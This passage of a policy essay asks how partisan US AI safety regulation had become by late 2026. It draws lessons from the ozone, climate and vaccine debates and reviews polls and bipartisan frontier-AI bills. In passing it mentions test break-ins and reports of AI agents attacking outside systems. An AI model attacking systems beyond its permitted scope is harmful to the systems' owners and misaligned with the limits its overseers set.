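Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres also tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. *Reason* suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard to stand out on the issue. Campaigns may also have chosen the subject in districts that were already difficult for Democrats. The advertising could still have had some effect under either explanation, but neither is evidence of a large one.

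Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters. This figure is of little use without the number of boosters among Republicans who survived in similar districts. Republicans were also unpopular for many other reasons. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every subject. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) describes a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, but Knox's findings make this result harder to interpret.

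This evidence best fits Hashim's conclusion that AI played a role but did not decide people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Very few people can have based their votes on AI safety in particular, since most of the advertising was about something else.

Politicians may still behave as though the issue had won or lost them the election. Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on advanced models early in 2027. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take 67 senators and two-thirds of the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign the law because he hates losing. If he vetoed it, voters would get a clearer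 party cue on AI safety than the whole 2026 campaign gave them.

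## Why some issues stay out of party politics

Researchers often choose to study an issue because it became partisan. They can nearly always find an accident, a scandal or an ambitious politician that seems to have made it partisan, but accidents and ambitious politicians are common, and many have no such effect. Similarly, someone who interviewed only divorced couples might conclude that arguments about money cause divorce, without noticing how many married couples have the same arguments.

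A better test is to compare an issue that became divisive with a similar one that did not. In the United States, climate change and ozone depletion roughly fit this description, as do the vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV) and hepatitis B.

### How ozone stayed out of the party fight

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and researchers had linked its loss to skin cancer in 1971. Americans soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate substances that might damage the ozone layer, and the next year the agency banned CFCs from most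 sprays.

At first, companies campaigned to discredit the theory, and a senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators that it was "purely speculative". The Reagan administration showed little interest in new limits in its first two years, and in 1982 American negotiators suggested that the ban on sprays had been a mistake.

In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957, and newspapers could describe the loss as a "hole". In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. It had made progress with substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and American firms expected to profit from selling the replacements. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join the limit, so that production would not move abroad.

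In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan to press for deep cuts in the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. His officials were divided until the Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits. The EPA's figures give an idea of the result. It expected the treaty to cost the United States $21 billion and to bring benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even a hundredth of those benefits would have exceeded the cost. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol that September, and the Senate ratified it in March 1988 with no votes against.

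Some politicians did try to make ozone partisan. During the 1992 election campaign, President George H. W. Bush mocked Al Gore as "Ozone Man", although Bush had brought forward the end of CFC production that year. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, two House Republicans introduced bills to undo the faster phase-out, and a subcommittee held hearings on whether scientists had distorted the evidence on ozone, global warming and dioxins. John Doolittle, one of the bills' sponsors, dismissed peer review as "mumbo-jumbo" (quoted in McCright and Dunlap, *Defeating Kyoto*, 2003). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Doomsday Déjà vu* later called the Montreal Protocol a cautionary tale.

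None of this brought CFCs back, although some of the same politicians, think tanks and scientists were attacking climate science at the same time with much more success. By 1995 manufacturers had invested in substitutes, so the critics of ozone science had few companies left to defend. Their task was also harder because they needed Congress to repeal a policy, while opponents of climate policy only needed it to do nothing.

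### How climate change became partisan

Climate change entered American politics in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate during a severe drought that global warming had begun (Dunlap and McCright, *The Climate Change Denial Campaign*). It was not yet a party issue. In 1992, under a Republican president, the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify the United Nations climate convention, which set no binding limits on emissions.

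The Senate's best-known climate vote, on the Byrd–Hagel resolution in July 1997, was also unanimous, at 95–0. Senators asked President Clinton not to sign any treaty that would seriously harm the economy, or that limited American emissions without setting limits for developing countries over the same period. Developing countries had not accepted the same timetable as developed countries even for CFCs, so the Senate was in effect ruling out any treaty other governments were likely to offer. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

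Sunstein attributes the two treaties' fates mainly to what Americans expected to gain and lose from them. An estimate he considers influential put Kyoto's cost to the United States at $325 billion, though the same economists' figures ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. One early government analysis projected that the average family's energy bills would rise by $70 to $110 a year. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household, a figure Sunstein thinks is wildly inflated. Britain's record supports his argument. It resisted CFC controls while one of its largest companies exported the chemicals, and later favoured Kyoto, whose target it had already nearly met.

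There are good objections to this explanation. In a response to a 2008 version of the article, Daniel Magraw argued that it played down important differences between the two problems and relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. The blog post *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* points out that national totals are a poor guide to what politicians will do. It matters who would pay, and much of the cost would have fallen on coal, oil and heavy industry. The expected cost can explain why both parties refused Kyoto in 1997, but not why they later disagreed about whether the planet was warming.

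McCright and Dunlap give part of the answer. They found that 14 conservative think tanks produced or circulated 224 documents on global warming between 1990 and 1997. In these, the think tanks argued that the evidence was weak, that warming would do good, or that the remedies would be worse than the problem. At the 37 congressional hearings McCright and Dunlap examined, industry representatives, think-tank fellows and five prominent sceptical scientists gave less than 10 per cent of the testimony in 1993 and 54 per cent in 1997. By 1996 seven large newspapers were citing the five sceptics about as often as five leading climate scientists.

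Some of these numbers are small. The five sceptics testified only six times from 1995 to 1997, and in 1997 they and the ordinary research scientists appeared just once per group. The think tanks' influence is also hard to separate from the effect of the 1994 election, which let Republicans choose the witnesses. McCright and Dunlap acknowledge other causes, including lobbying by fossil fuel companies, half-hearted campaigning by environmental groups, and the slowness of warming. They also note that the think tanks' campaign had not noticeably changed public opinion by 1998.

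Public opinion divided later. The table shows the percentage of people in each party who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
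|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 points |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 points |
| 2009 | 32% | 68% | 36 points |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 points |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 points |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 points |

Until 2008, Democrats' views on climate change shifted more than Republicans' did, although the split is often described as Republicans turning against climate science. In Gallup's polling, the Democratic figure rose by 24 points while the Republican figure fell by 6. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, released in 2006, probably persuaded mostly people who already liked him. The Republican figure then fell ten points in the first year of Obama's presidency. Gallup asked the question each March, so this drop came before the climate scientists' emails leaked in November 2009.

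Dunlap, in an article for Gallup, dates the start of the wider split over the environment to the late 1990s and thinks voters were following party leaders and commentators such as Rush Limbaugh. Merkley and Stecula's research on party cues in the news supports this, though they found the strongest link with cues from Democrats. Ignorance is not a good explanation for the split, because McCright and Dunlap (2011) found in Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 that better-educated Democrats were more concerned about global warming than other Democrats, while among Republicans education made less difference or was linked to less concern.

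The division has lasted even though some of its original causes weakened. DuPont and BP left the main industry group opposing climate policy in 1997, and Shell, Ford and General Motors followed by 2000, but Republican leaders did not change course with them. In 2003 the Senate voted 55–43 against a cap on emissions proposed by the Republican senator John McCain and the Democrat Joseph Lieberman. Pew Research Center (2026) has found a partisan gap of at least 46 points on whether human activity causes climate change in every survey since 2016. A company's change of position seems to help most if it comes before a party has committed itself, as DuPont's did on ozone.

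Ozone depletion and climate change differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a single cause. Replacing CFCs affected a few products, while cutting carbon emissions affects almost everything people buy. Skin cancer is easier to picture than a gradual rise in temperature. A Republican president championed the ozone treaty, and a Democratic vice-president became the politician most associated with climate policy. The parties were also further apart on most subjects by the late 1990s than in 1987, so an ozone treaty that reached the Senate ten years later might have met more opposition. The Senate's votes on ozone show what legislators wanted, but they are weak evidence of how each party's voters felt.

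### Hepatitis B and HPV vaccines

Hepatitis B and HPV are viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. In the 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all children, and one state after another required it for school. Hardly anyone objected. In 2006 the CDC recommended the new HPV vaccine, Gardasil, for girls of 11 and 12, and an angry national argument followed. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it in the next few years, but only Virginia's did, after the manufacturer, Merck, had agreed to open a plant there.

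In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan, 2013), the law professor Dan Kahan blames the dispute over HPV vaccination on the way Merck introduced its vaccine, Gardasil. The usual explanation is that HPV vaccination raised the subjects of teenage sex and parents' rights. On the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Kahan calls this explanation incomplete because the hepatitis B vaccine raised the same subjects.

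*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) describes Merck's decisions in more detail. Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration for fast-track approval, which is available only for serious conditions. The condition was cervical cancer, so the agency approved the vaccine only for girls and women, and it became a "girls only" shot against a sexually transmitted disease. Merck then paid for a campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine, working through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights.

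Merck also gave money to the Republican governor of Texas, Rick Perry, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. Reporters discovered the donations, the legislature overturned the order, and Merck ended its campaign. Merck may have hurried because a rival vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline was on its way. Kahan argues that with normal approval, both vaccines would have become available for boys and girls about three years later.

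The hepatitis B vaccine had attracted much less public attention than Gardasil, the HPV vaccine. State legislatures had long ago let public health boards decide which vaccinations schools required, so there was no bill to fight over and interest groups had little reason to seek publicity. Most parents heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their child's doctor, whereas they heard about Gardasil from news reports in which people they liked opposed people they disliked. Groups on the religious right had said in advance that they would not oppose Gardasil itself, only a legal requirement to get it.

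Experiments by Kahan and his colleagues give some support for this. People who valued traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to see the HPV vaccine as riskier than people with more egalitarian views, and reading balanced information widened the gap. But both groups gave great weight to public health experts, and would probably accept their advice if they saw no signs that the vaccine was a matter of group conflict.

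In the terms used earlier, the HPV dispute was highly politicised but only partly partisan, and less partisan than Kahan and Landrum suggest. Rick Perry, a Republican governor, issued the Texas order, legislators from both parties voted to overturn it, and his rivals for the Republican presidential nomination were still attacking him over it in 2011. The vaccine divided people by religion and moral outlook, which overlapped with party but also split the Republicans.

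The comparison has other weaknesses. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so officials could recommend the vaccine without talking much about sex. Gardasil was expensive, at about $360 for three doses, and arrived when cable news and the internet had made it easier to start a national argument. Hepatitis B vaccination stayed above 90 per cent during the HPV dispute, while by 2013 only 33 per cent of adolescent girls and 7 per cent of boys had completed the HPV series. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school and almost none required the HPV vaccine, which would have produced a large difference even without the dispute.

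Rhode Island required HPV vaccination in 2015 through the ordinary administrative process, and the requirement survived protests from some parents. This fits Kahan's argument, and suggests that the process mattered even for a vaccine that had already been politically controversial. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from one small, mostly Democratic state.

Childhood vaccines became politically contested even though they had previously caused little controversy. KFF Health News describes how arguments over mandates turned vaccination into a question of personal liberty, and how doubts about COVID-19 vaccines on the right then spread to measles and polio vaccines. The hepatitis B vaccine, Kahan's example of an uncontroversial success, became controversial too. In December 2025, federal advisers appointed by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. voted to stop recommending it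 for all newborns.

### Five conditions that seem to protect an issue

These cases suggest five conditions that make a party fight less likely. The table is a rough judgement of which ones each case met.

| Condition | Ozone | Climate | Hepatitis B vaccine | HPV vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap remedy | Yes | No | Yes | Less so |
| Industry's consent | From 1986 | Partly, after 1997 | Yes | Yes |
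| Sponsors in both parties | Yes | A few | Hardly needed | A few |
| A quiet route to adoption | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Little fit with existing divides | Mostly | No | Yes | No |

No single condition is enough to keep an issue out of party politics. Merck's enthusiasm for the HPV vaccine caused much of the political trouble over it. An issue can also stay out of party politics despite heavy publicity, as the ozone hole did while it was front-page news around the world.

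In both pairs, the issue that became partisan fit existing political divides and the other did not, but this condition is also the easiest to read into the past. A vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease could have offended religious conservatives in the 1990s as easily as in 2006. Because we know what happened, it may seem obvious now that only one of the two vaccines fit the culture war. Kahan's account implies that sponsors and procedures can create the fit.

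### Which conditions hold for AI safety

Some AI safety rules would cost developers far more than others. Publishing test results or hiring an auditor costs a large developer little compared with training a model, so modest rules like these resemble the ozone case. Slowing down the development of new models could cost it a great deal, and politicians who worry about China would also weigh the loss of America's lead. In the ozone case, DuPont could sell a different chemical that kept food just as cold. No AI developer has a reliable way to make models safe without making them slower to build or less capable, so a pause looks more like climate policy.

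The AI industry is split over regulation, as the rival super PACs showed. DuPont supported limits once it expected them to bind foreign competitors too, and the same expectation might persuade more AI companies to support regulation, since they say they cannot slow down alone. But a company that pushes too hard for a law can make people suspicious of its role, as Merck did, and Anthropic already faces that suspicion.

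AI safety has sponsors in both parties, as the Thune–Klobuchar and Lieu–Moran proposals show. Of the five conditions, this is the most encouraging for anyone hoping to avoid a party split. But climate policy became a Democratic cause even though a prominent Republican sponsored the McCain–Lieberman bill.

AI safety regulation would be hard to establish without attracting public attention. State health boards could add a vaccine to a list of required vaccines because legislatures had given them that power long before, and Congress gave the EPA authority over ozone ten years before the Montreal Protocol. No federal agency has a comparable mandate for the safety of advanced AI. Congress would first have to create one by law, probably amid public dispute, and only then could officials settle the details in private. Policy made with little public attention also tends to favour the companies being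 regulated.

Whether AI safety fits an existing party divide depends on what people connect it with. Linking it to the environment is particularly risky because Democrats and Republicans already differ in how much they worry about environmental problems. In Gallup's March poll, 46 per cent of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres (UPI, 2026). On nearly every environmental problem in the poll, a majority of Democrats worried a great deal, while the share of Republicans who did ranged from 6 to 38 per cent. Many Republicans oppose a data centre near their home, but they may be less willing to join a campaign presented as environmental.

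### Should AI safety advocates avoid partisanship?

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about whether to keep the subject out of party politics. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for keeping it out. It compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which would make people wonder whether she believed the asteroid was coming.

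The essay accepts that licensing, treaties and limits on computing power are political and that advocates have to argue for them. It objects to advocates arguing in public about anything else, such as immigration or housing. It says climate campaigners' appeal should have reached everyone, but fossil fuel companies worked to make the subject look left-wing, the remedies sounded like what the left already wanted, and activists reinforced that impression by taking up other left-wing causes. The essay recommends that AI safety organisations look for allies in both parties, have their public representatives keep quiet about other subjects, and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself.

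The best argument for this position is how unstable American climate policy became after the parties divided over it. Democratic presidents joined the Paris climate agreement twice, and Donald Trump left it twice. In 2022 Democrats passed the country's largest climate law without a Republican vote, and three years later Republicans cut short many of its tax credits, again with no votes from the other party. Companies had trouble planning around either policy. An AI safety rule that disappeared whenever the White House changed hands might not be in force when a dangerous model appeared.

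The essay is less convincing about the effect of activists' other causes. It offers no evidence that these causes reduced support for climate policy by much, and the partisan gap had already reached 34 points by 2008, ten years before Greta Thunberg began her school strike. McCright and Dunlap put more weight on organised opposition, which advocates cannot prevent by keeping quiet about other causes. Still, advocates would lose little by avoiding unrelated subjects, and doing so would deprive opponents of an easy line of attack.

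One commenter on the essay argues almost the opposite. He thinks some safety-minded people kept their distance from the left and joined AI companies, where they helped speed up the race they feared. If they had joined the left, he argues, they would have been more suspicious of commercial motives and gained a large movement that already distrusted the companies. The essay's author replies that much of the left doubts that AI is powerful at all, and that Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis have shown real concern. Another commenter doubts that regulation is inherently left-wing and expects AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead. That split could form more easily in Europe, where parties already disagree about international institutions.

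The strongest argument for accepting partisanship is that parties get laws passed. A proposal that both parties mildly like can wait for years because neither gains from spending time on it, as Dragu and Fan's model of campaigns would predict. A party that has made a promise to its voters has a reason to keep it. No Democrat in Congress voted for the Fourteenth Amendment, which promised equal protection of the laws after the Civil War. No Republican voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act in 2010, and it survived seven years later when Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency, by which time millions of people had insurance they did not want to lose. Consensus can also mean inaction, as in 1997, when the Senate was as united on climate policy as it has ever been and agreed not to act.

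An AI safety law might not build up that kind of support, because people with health insurance know they have it, while nobody can point to the disaster that an audit prevented. In this respect it is closer to the climate tax credits, and perhaps more fragile, because the credits at least gave some companies and homeowners money to defend.

Others defend political conflict on principle. *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* argues that a few companies are gaining power over work, health care and public debate. It also argues that deciding what counts as "safe" means choosing between values such as efficiency and privacy, and that experts have no special authority to make such choices. The essay relies on the political theorist Robert Dahl and the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal chance to take part in it. It proposes citizens' assemblies, public audits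 and governing bodies that include the people affected.

This is a good argument against leaving AI to a closed circle of specialists, but it supports politicisation more than partisanship. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot can argue fiercely without dividing into Republicans and Democrats. But assemblies cannot pass laws, and nearly all legislators in the United States belong to one of those two parties. Anyone who wants the public to control AI companies will probably have to win over at least one party.

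Both sides should be careful about saying that AI safety has already become partisan. Kahan warned in 2013 that journalists who wrote of growing distrust of vaccines, while vaccination rates were steady, could create the distrust they described. Similarly, telling Republicans that people like them oppose AI safety might persuade some of them to oppose it too.

For the next two years, the choice between a partisan and a bipartisan approach may matter less than the argument suggests, because Trump's veto means a purely Democratic law would probably have to wait until at least 2029. Advocates who expect dangerous systems before then need Republican support. If they expect a longer wait, they can reasonably ask whether a strong law from one party, with some risk of repeal, would be better than a weak law from both. Until 2029, they can try the partisan approach mainly in state legislatures that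 one party controls, such as California's.

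## How partisan AI safety regulation was by December 2026

Whether advocates can still keep AI safety out of party politics depends on how far the parties had already divided over it by December 2026. Polls can show how divided voters were, and the party membership of bill sponsors gives some evidence of how divided politicians were.

A partisan gap of 20 points can arise when most Republicans are on one side of a question and most Democrats are on the other, or when majorities of both parties agree but one majority is larger. Only in the first case is the issue partisan in the sense that the parties hold opposed positions, although the second case can develop into the first.

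### What each party's voters thought

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly. The share was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans.

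Pew Research Center has followed opinion on AI for longer. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) describes two of its 2025 surveys. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares answers from 2024 and February 2026. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll that a Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran together. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive group that also advises on political messages, so its questions deserve more caution. The Washington Times (2026) reports results from the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies.

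| Subject | Opinion | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026, 2,140 adults | 54% | 76% | 22 points |
| General concern | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025, 5,023 adults | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| Human control | Government should make it a high priority | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Similar | Similar | Small |
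| Regulation | Want more regulation of AI | Navigator, October 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 points |
| Regulation | Rules should protect the public before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | 77% | 83% | 6 points |
| Trust in government | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025, 3,605 adults | 54% | 36% | 18 points |
| Trust in government | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew, February 2026, adults | 61% | 74% | 13 points |
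| Other countries | The US should coordinate its approach with them | Fox News, May 2026 | About 40% | About 60% | About 20 points |
| Other countries | Competing with them should be a high priority | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Higher | Lower | Wide |
| Environment | Minimising harm should be a high priority | AP-NORC, September 2026 | Lower | Higher | Wide |
| AI companies | Little or no confidence in them to develop AI responsibly | Pew, February 2026, adults | 53% | 65% | 12 points |
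| AI companies | OpenAI's reputation score | Axios Harris, 2026 | Higher | Lower | 12 points |

Among the AI questions with exact figures, the partisan gap was largest on the pace of AI, but most people in both parties gave the same answer. On climate change, by contrast, the gap Gallup measured had reached 54 points by 2026, and the two parties' majorities disagreed. Among the AI questions with figures, the majorities disagreed only about trusting the United States to regulate AI and about coordinating with other countries.

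None of these questions is about whether a company should have to test a model before releasing it. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. But people can support a test without having considered what it would cost or whether China would do the same. Americans in the September Politico poll were much less sure about slowing down when the possibility of falling behind other countries was mentioned.

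Navigator's political leaning does not seem to have distorted its main result much. Navigator found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, by Rasmussen Reports, which has a conservative reputation, found that 64 per cent of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI. The questions differed, but pollsters with opposite leanings would not usually get such similar results if either had pushed people hard towards an answer.

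Age sometimes divided voters more than party did. In the Fox News poll, 88 per cent of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 66 per cent of those under 30. This 22-point gap was more than three times the partisan gap on the same question. Yet Ortutay and Sanders report that adults under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60.

### How the gap changed, and when

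Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. Anderson and Bishop report that in 2021, 31 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a smaller share than among Republicans. By 2023 the figures were 46 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans. Concern then fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, and in June 2025 both were at about 50 per cent.

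Confidence in the government changed even more. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the Republican figure had fallen to 61 per cent and the Democratic figure had risen to 74 per cent, so a 16-point gap had become a 13-point gap in the other direction. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. Many people were probably judging the president as much as the government's ability to understand AI.

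Democrats' and Republicans' views of AI companies also diverged over the same period. In 2024, about 60 per cent of each party had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026, that share was 12 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The party gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew in the same direction.

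Republicans' and Democrats' scores for Anthropic differed by only one point in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, the first to include the company. Earlier that year, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. If voters had closely followed Trump's lead, Republicans would probably have liked the company much less than Democrats did. Many voters may not have heard of the quarrel, or it may have offset Republicans' warmer view of AI companies in general. Both explanations are hard to test because the poll has no score for Anthropic from before the quarrel.

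All of these changes came before the events that made AI safety so prominent in the second half of 2026. Anthropic disclosed the first test break-ins on 30 July, Coxon resigned on 8 September, and most of the campaign advertising came later. These events cannot have caused the gap that Pew measured in February.

These episodes probably did increase attention to AI. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. That was about the same as for crime or taxes, but far below the 61 per cent for inflation. Support for more regulation grew much less, from 60 to 66 per cent over the same ten months. In Rasmussen's polls it rose from 61 per cent in March to 64 per cent in September, a change within the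 margin of error.

Trump's return to office is probably the main reason for the reversal in confidence, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Between the two Pew surveys, AI models also became much more capable, more people used them at work, and companies announced huge data centres. Each of these could have affected Democrats and Republicans differently. Some voters who disliked Trump may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would make Republicans as a group more confident in his government even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

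The same problem will arise with any later poll. If Pew repeats its question in February 2027 and the gap has narrowed, one reason could be that Coxon's warning alarmed Republicans. But Democrats will also have just taken control of Congress, and they may trust "the government" more for that reason alone. Researchers would learn more by interviewing the same people before and after an event, as Gabriel Lenz did for election campaigns, or by telling a random half of a sample where Trump stands.

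### Why polls disagreed about which party people trusted

Three polls in September 2026 on which party people trusted more on AI seemed to give three different results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that Republicans led by 42 per cent to 40 in a *New York Times*/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans.

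Much of the difference between the first and third results comes from the answers people could give. AP-NORC let people say they trusted neither party, as 39 per cent did, or both equally, as nearly 20 per cent did. In the *Times*/Siena poll, 82 per cent chose one party or the other. Among people who chose a party, Democrats had 52 per cent in the AP-NORC poll and 49 per cent in the *Times*/Siena poll. Sampling error could easily explain a difference that small.

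Rasmussen's result is harder to reconcile with the others. It surveyed 1,074 likely voters, whereas AP-NORC surveyed all adults, including many who do not vote and may have little loyalty to a party. Democrats were doing well among likely voters that month, and people tend to say the party they plan to vote for is better on most subjects. Rasmussen also did its interviews after Trump's 14 September post calling the danger from AI a hoax, while *Times*/Siena must have done most or all of its interviews before it. The post may have reduced trust in Republicans somewhat, but AP-NORC polled even later and found the parties almost level, so any such effect is unlikely to have lasted.

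A two-point lead for either party means very little. The views within each party are more informative. Only about half of each party's supporters in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten thought neither would. If supporters had learned from their leaders that AI safety was a Democratic or Republican cause, more of them would presumably have chosen their own party.

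### Who sponsored the main bills

Most of the leading bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) had sponsors in both parties. The exception was the ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who both caucus with the Democrats. The table shows four of the other bills.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main provisions | Status at the November election |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, Republicans, and Lori Trahan, Democrat, with others | Independent audits, reports of serious incidents and a three-year freeze on some state laws | Introduced in July, no floor vote |
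| Thune–Klobuchar proposal | John Thune and Ted Cruz, Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | A duty to guard against catastrophic risks and federal power to block a release | Still under negotiation |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Ted Lieu, Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican | A kill switch and federal power to order a shutdown | No floor vote |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley, Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Testing of advanced models by the Energy Department | Introduced in 2025, no floor vote |

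The FRONTIER Act developed from the draft that House Democrats rejected in June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with five cosponsors. Its requirements would depend on the developer's size, and the strictest would apply to the few companies that build the most advanced models.

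Pre-emption remained the bill's main political problem. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that it made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also rejected it. But the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what his party was doing on AI, which let him take credit for the bill's aims without promising to vote for it.

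Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had a better chance of getting a law through the Senate, since Thune led the majority and Cruz chaired the relevant committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on their plan. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could go to court if the government blocked a model. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

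On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that unless the parties agreed, his committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

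Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not in the talks but made an agreement harder to reach. She opposed light rules and did not want a weak federal standard to replace state laws. Her own plan, published in October, included mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026). Other Democrats therefore might not support a bill with Klobuchar's name on it, just as Trump might not support one with Thune's. On the day Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that Thune had said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me".

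The other two bills had committed sponsors but were not scheduled for a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced theirs in September 2025. According to Reason (2025), it would require companies to give the Energy Department all relevant information about their models for testing and approval. A year later, after the reports of AI agents attacking outside systems, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) treats their letter as part of a broader revival of cooperation between the parties. But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, and the Senate was not ready to either.

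A politician risks little by sponsoring a bill with someone from the other party. Bipartisan sponsorship shows that members of both parties can support an idea without much fear of punishment, but not that either party will vote for it. The best evidence of where the parties stand would be a recorded vote on AI safety itself, and neither chamber had held one on these bills by the election. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 was about pre-emption rather than safety itself.

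The sponsors also disagreed about which federal department should have authority, though not along party lines. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, while Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Trahan argued that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, and keep it away from the national security agencies. A legislator of either party could reasonably prefer any of the three departments.

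### Britain and the European Union

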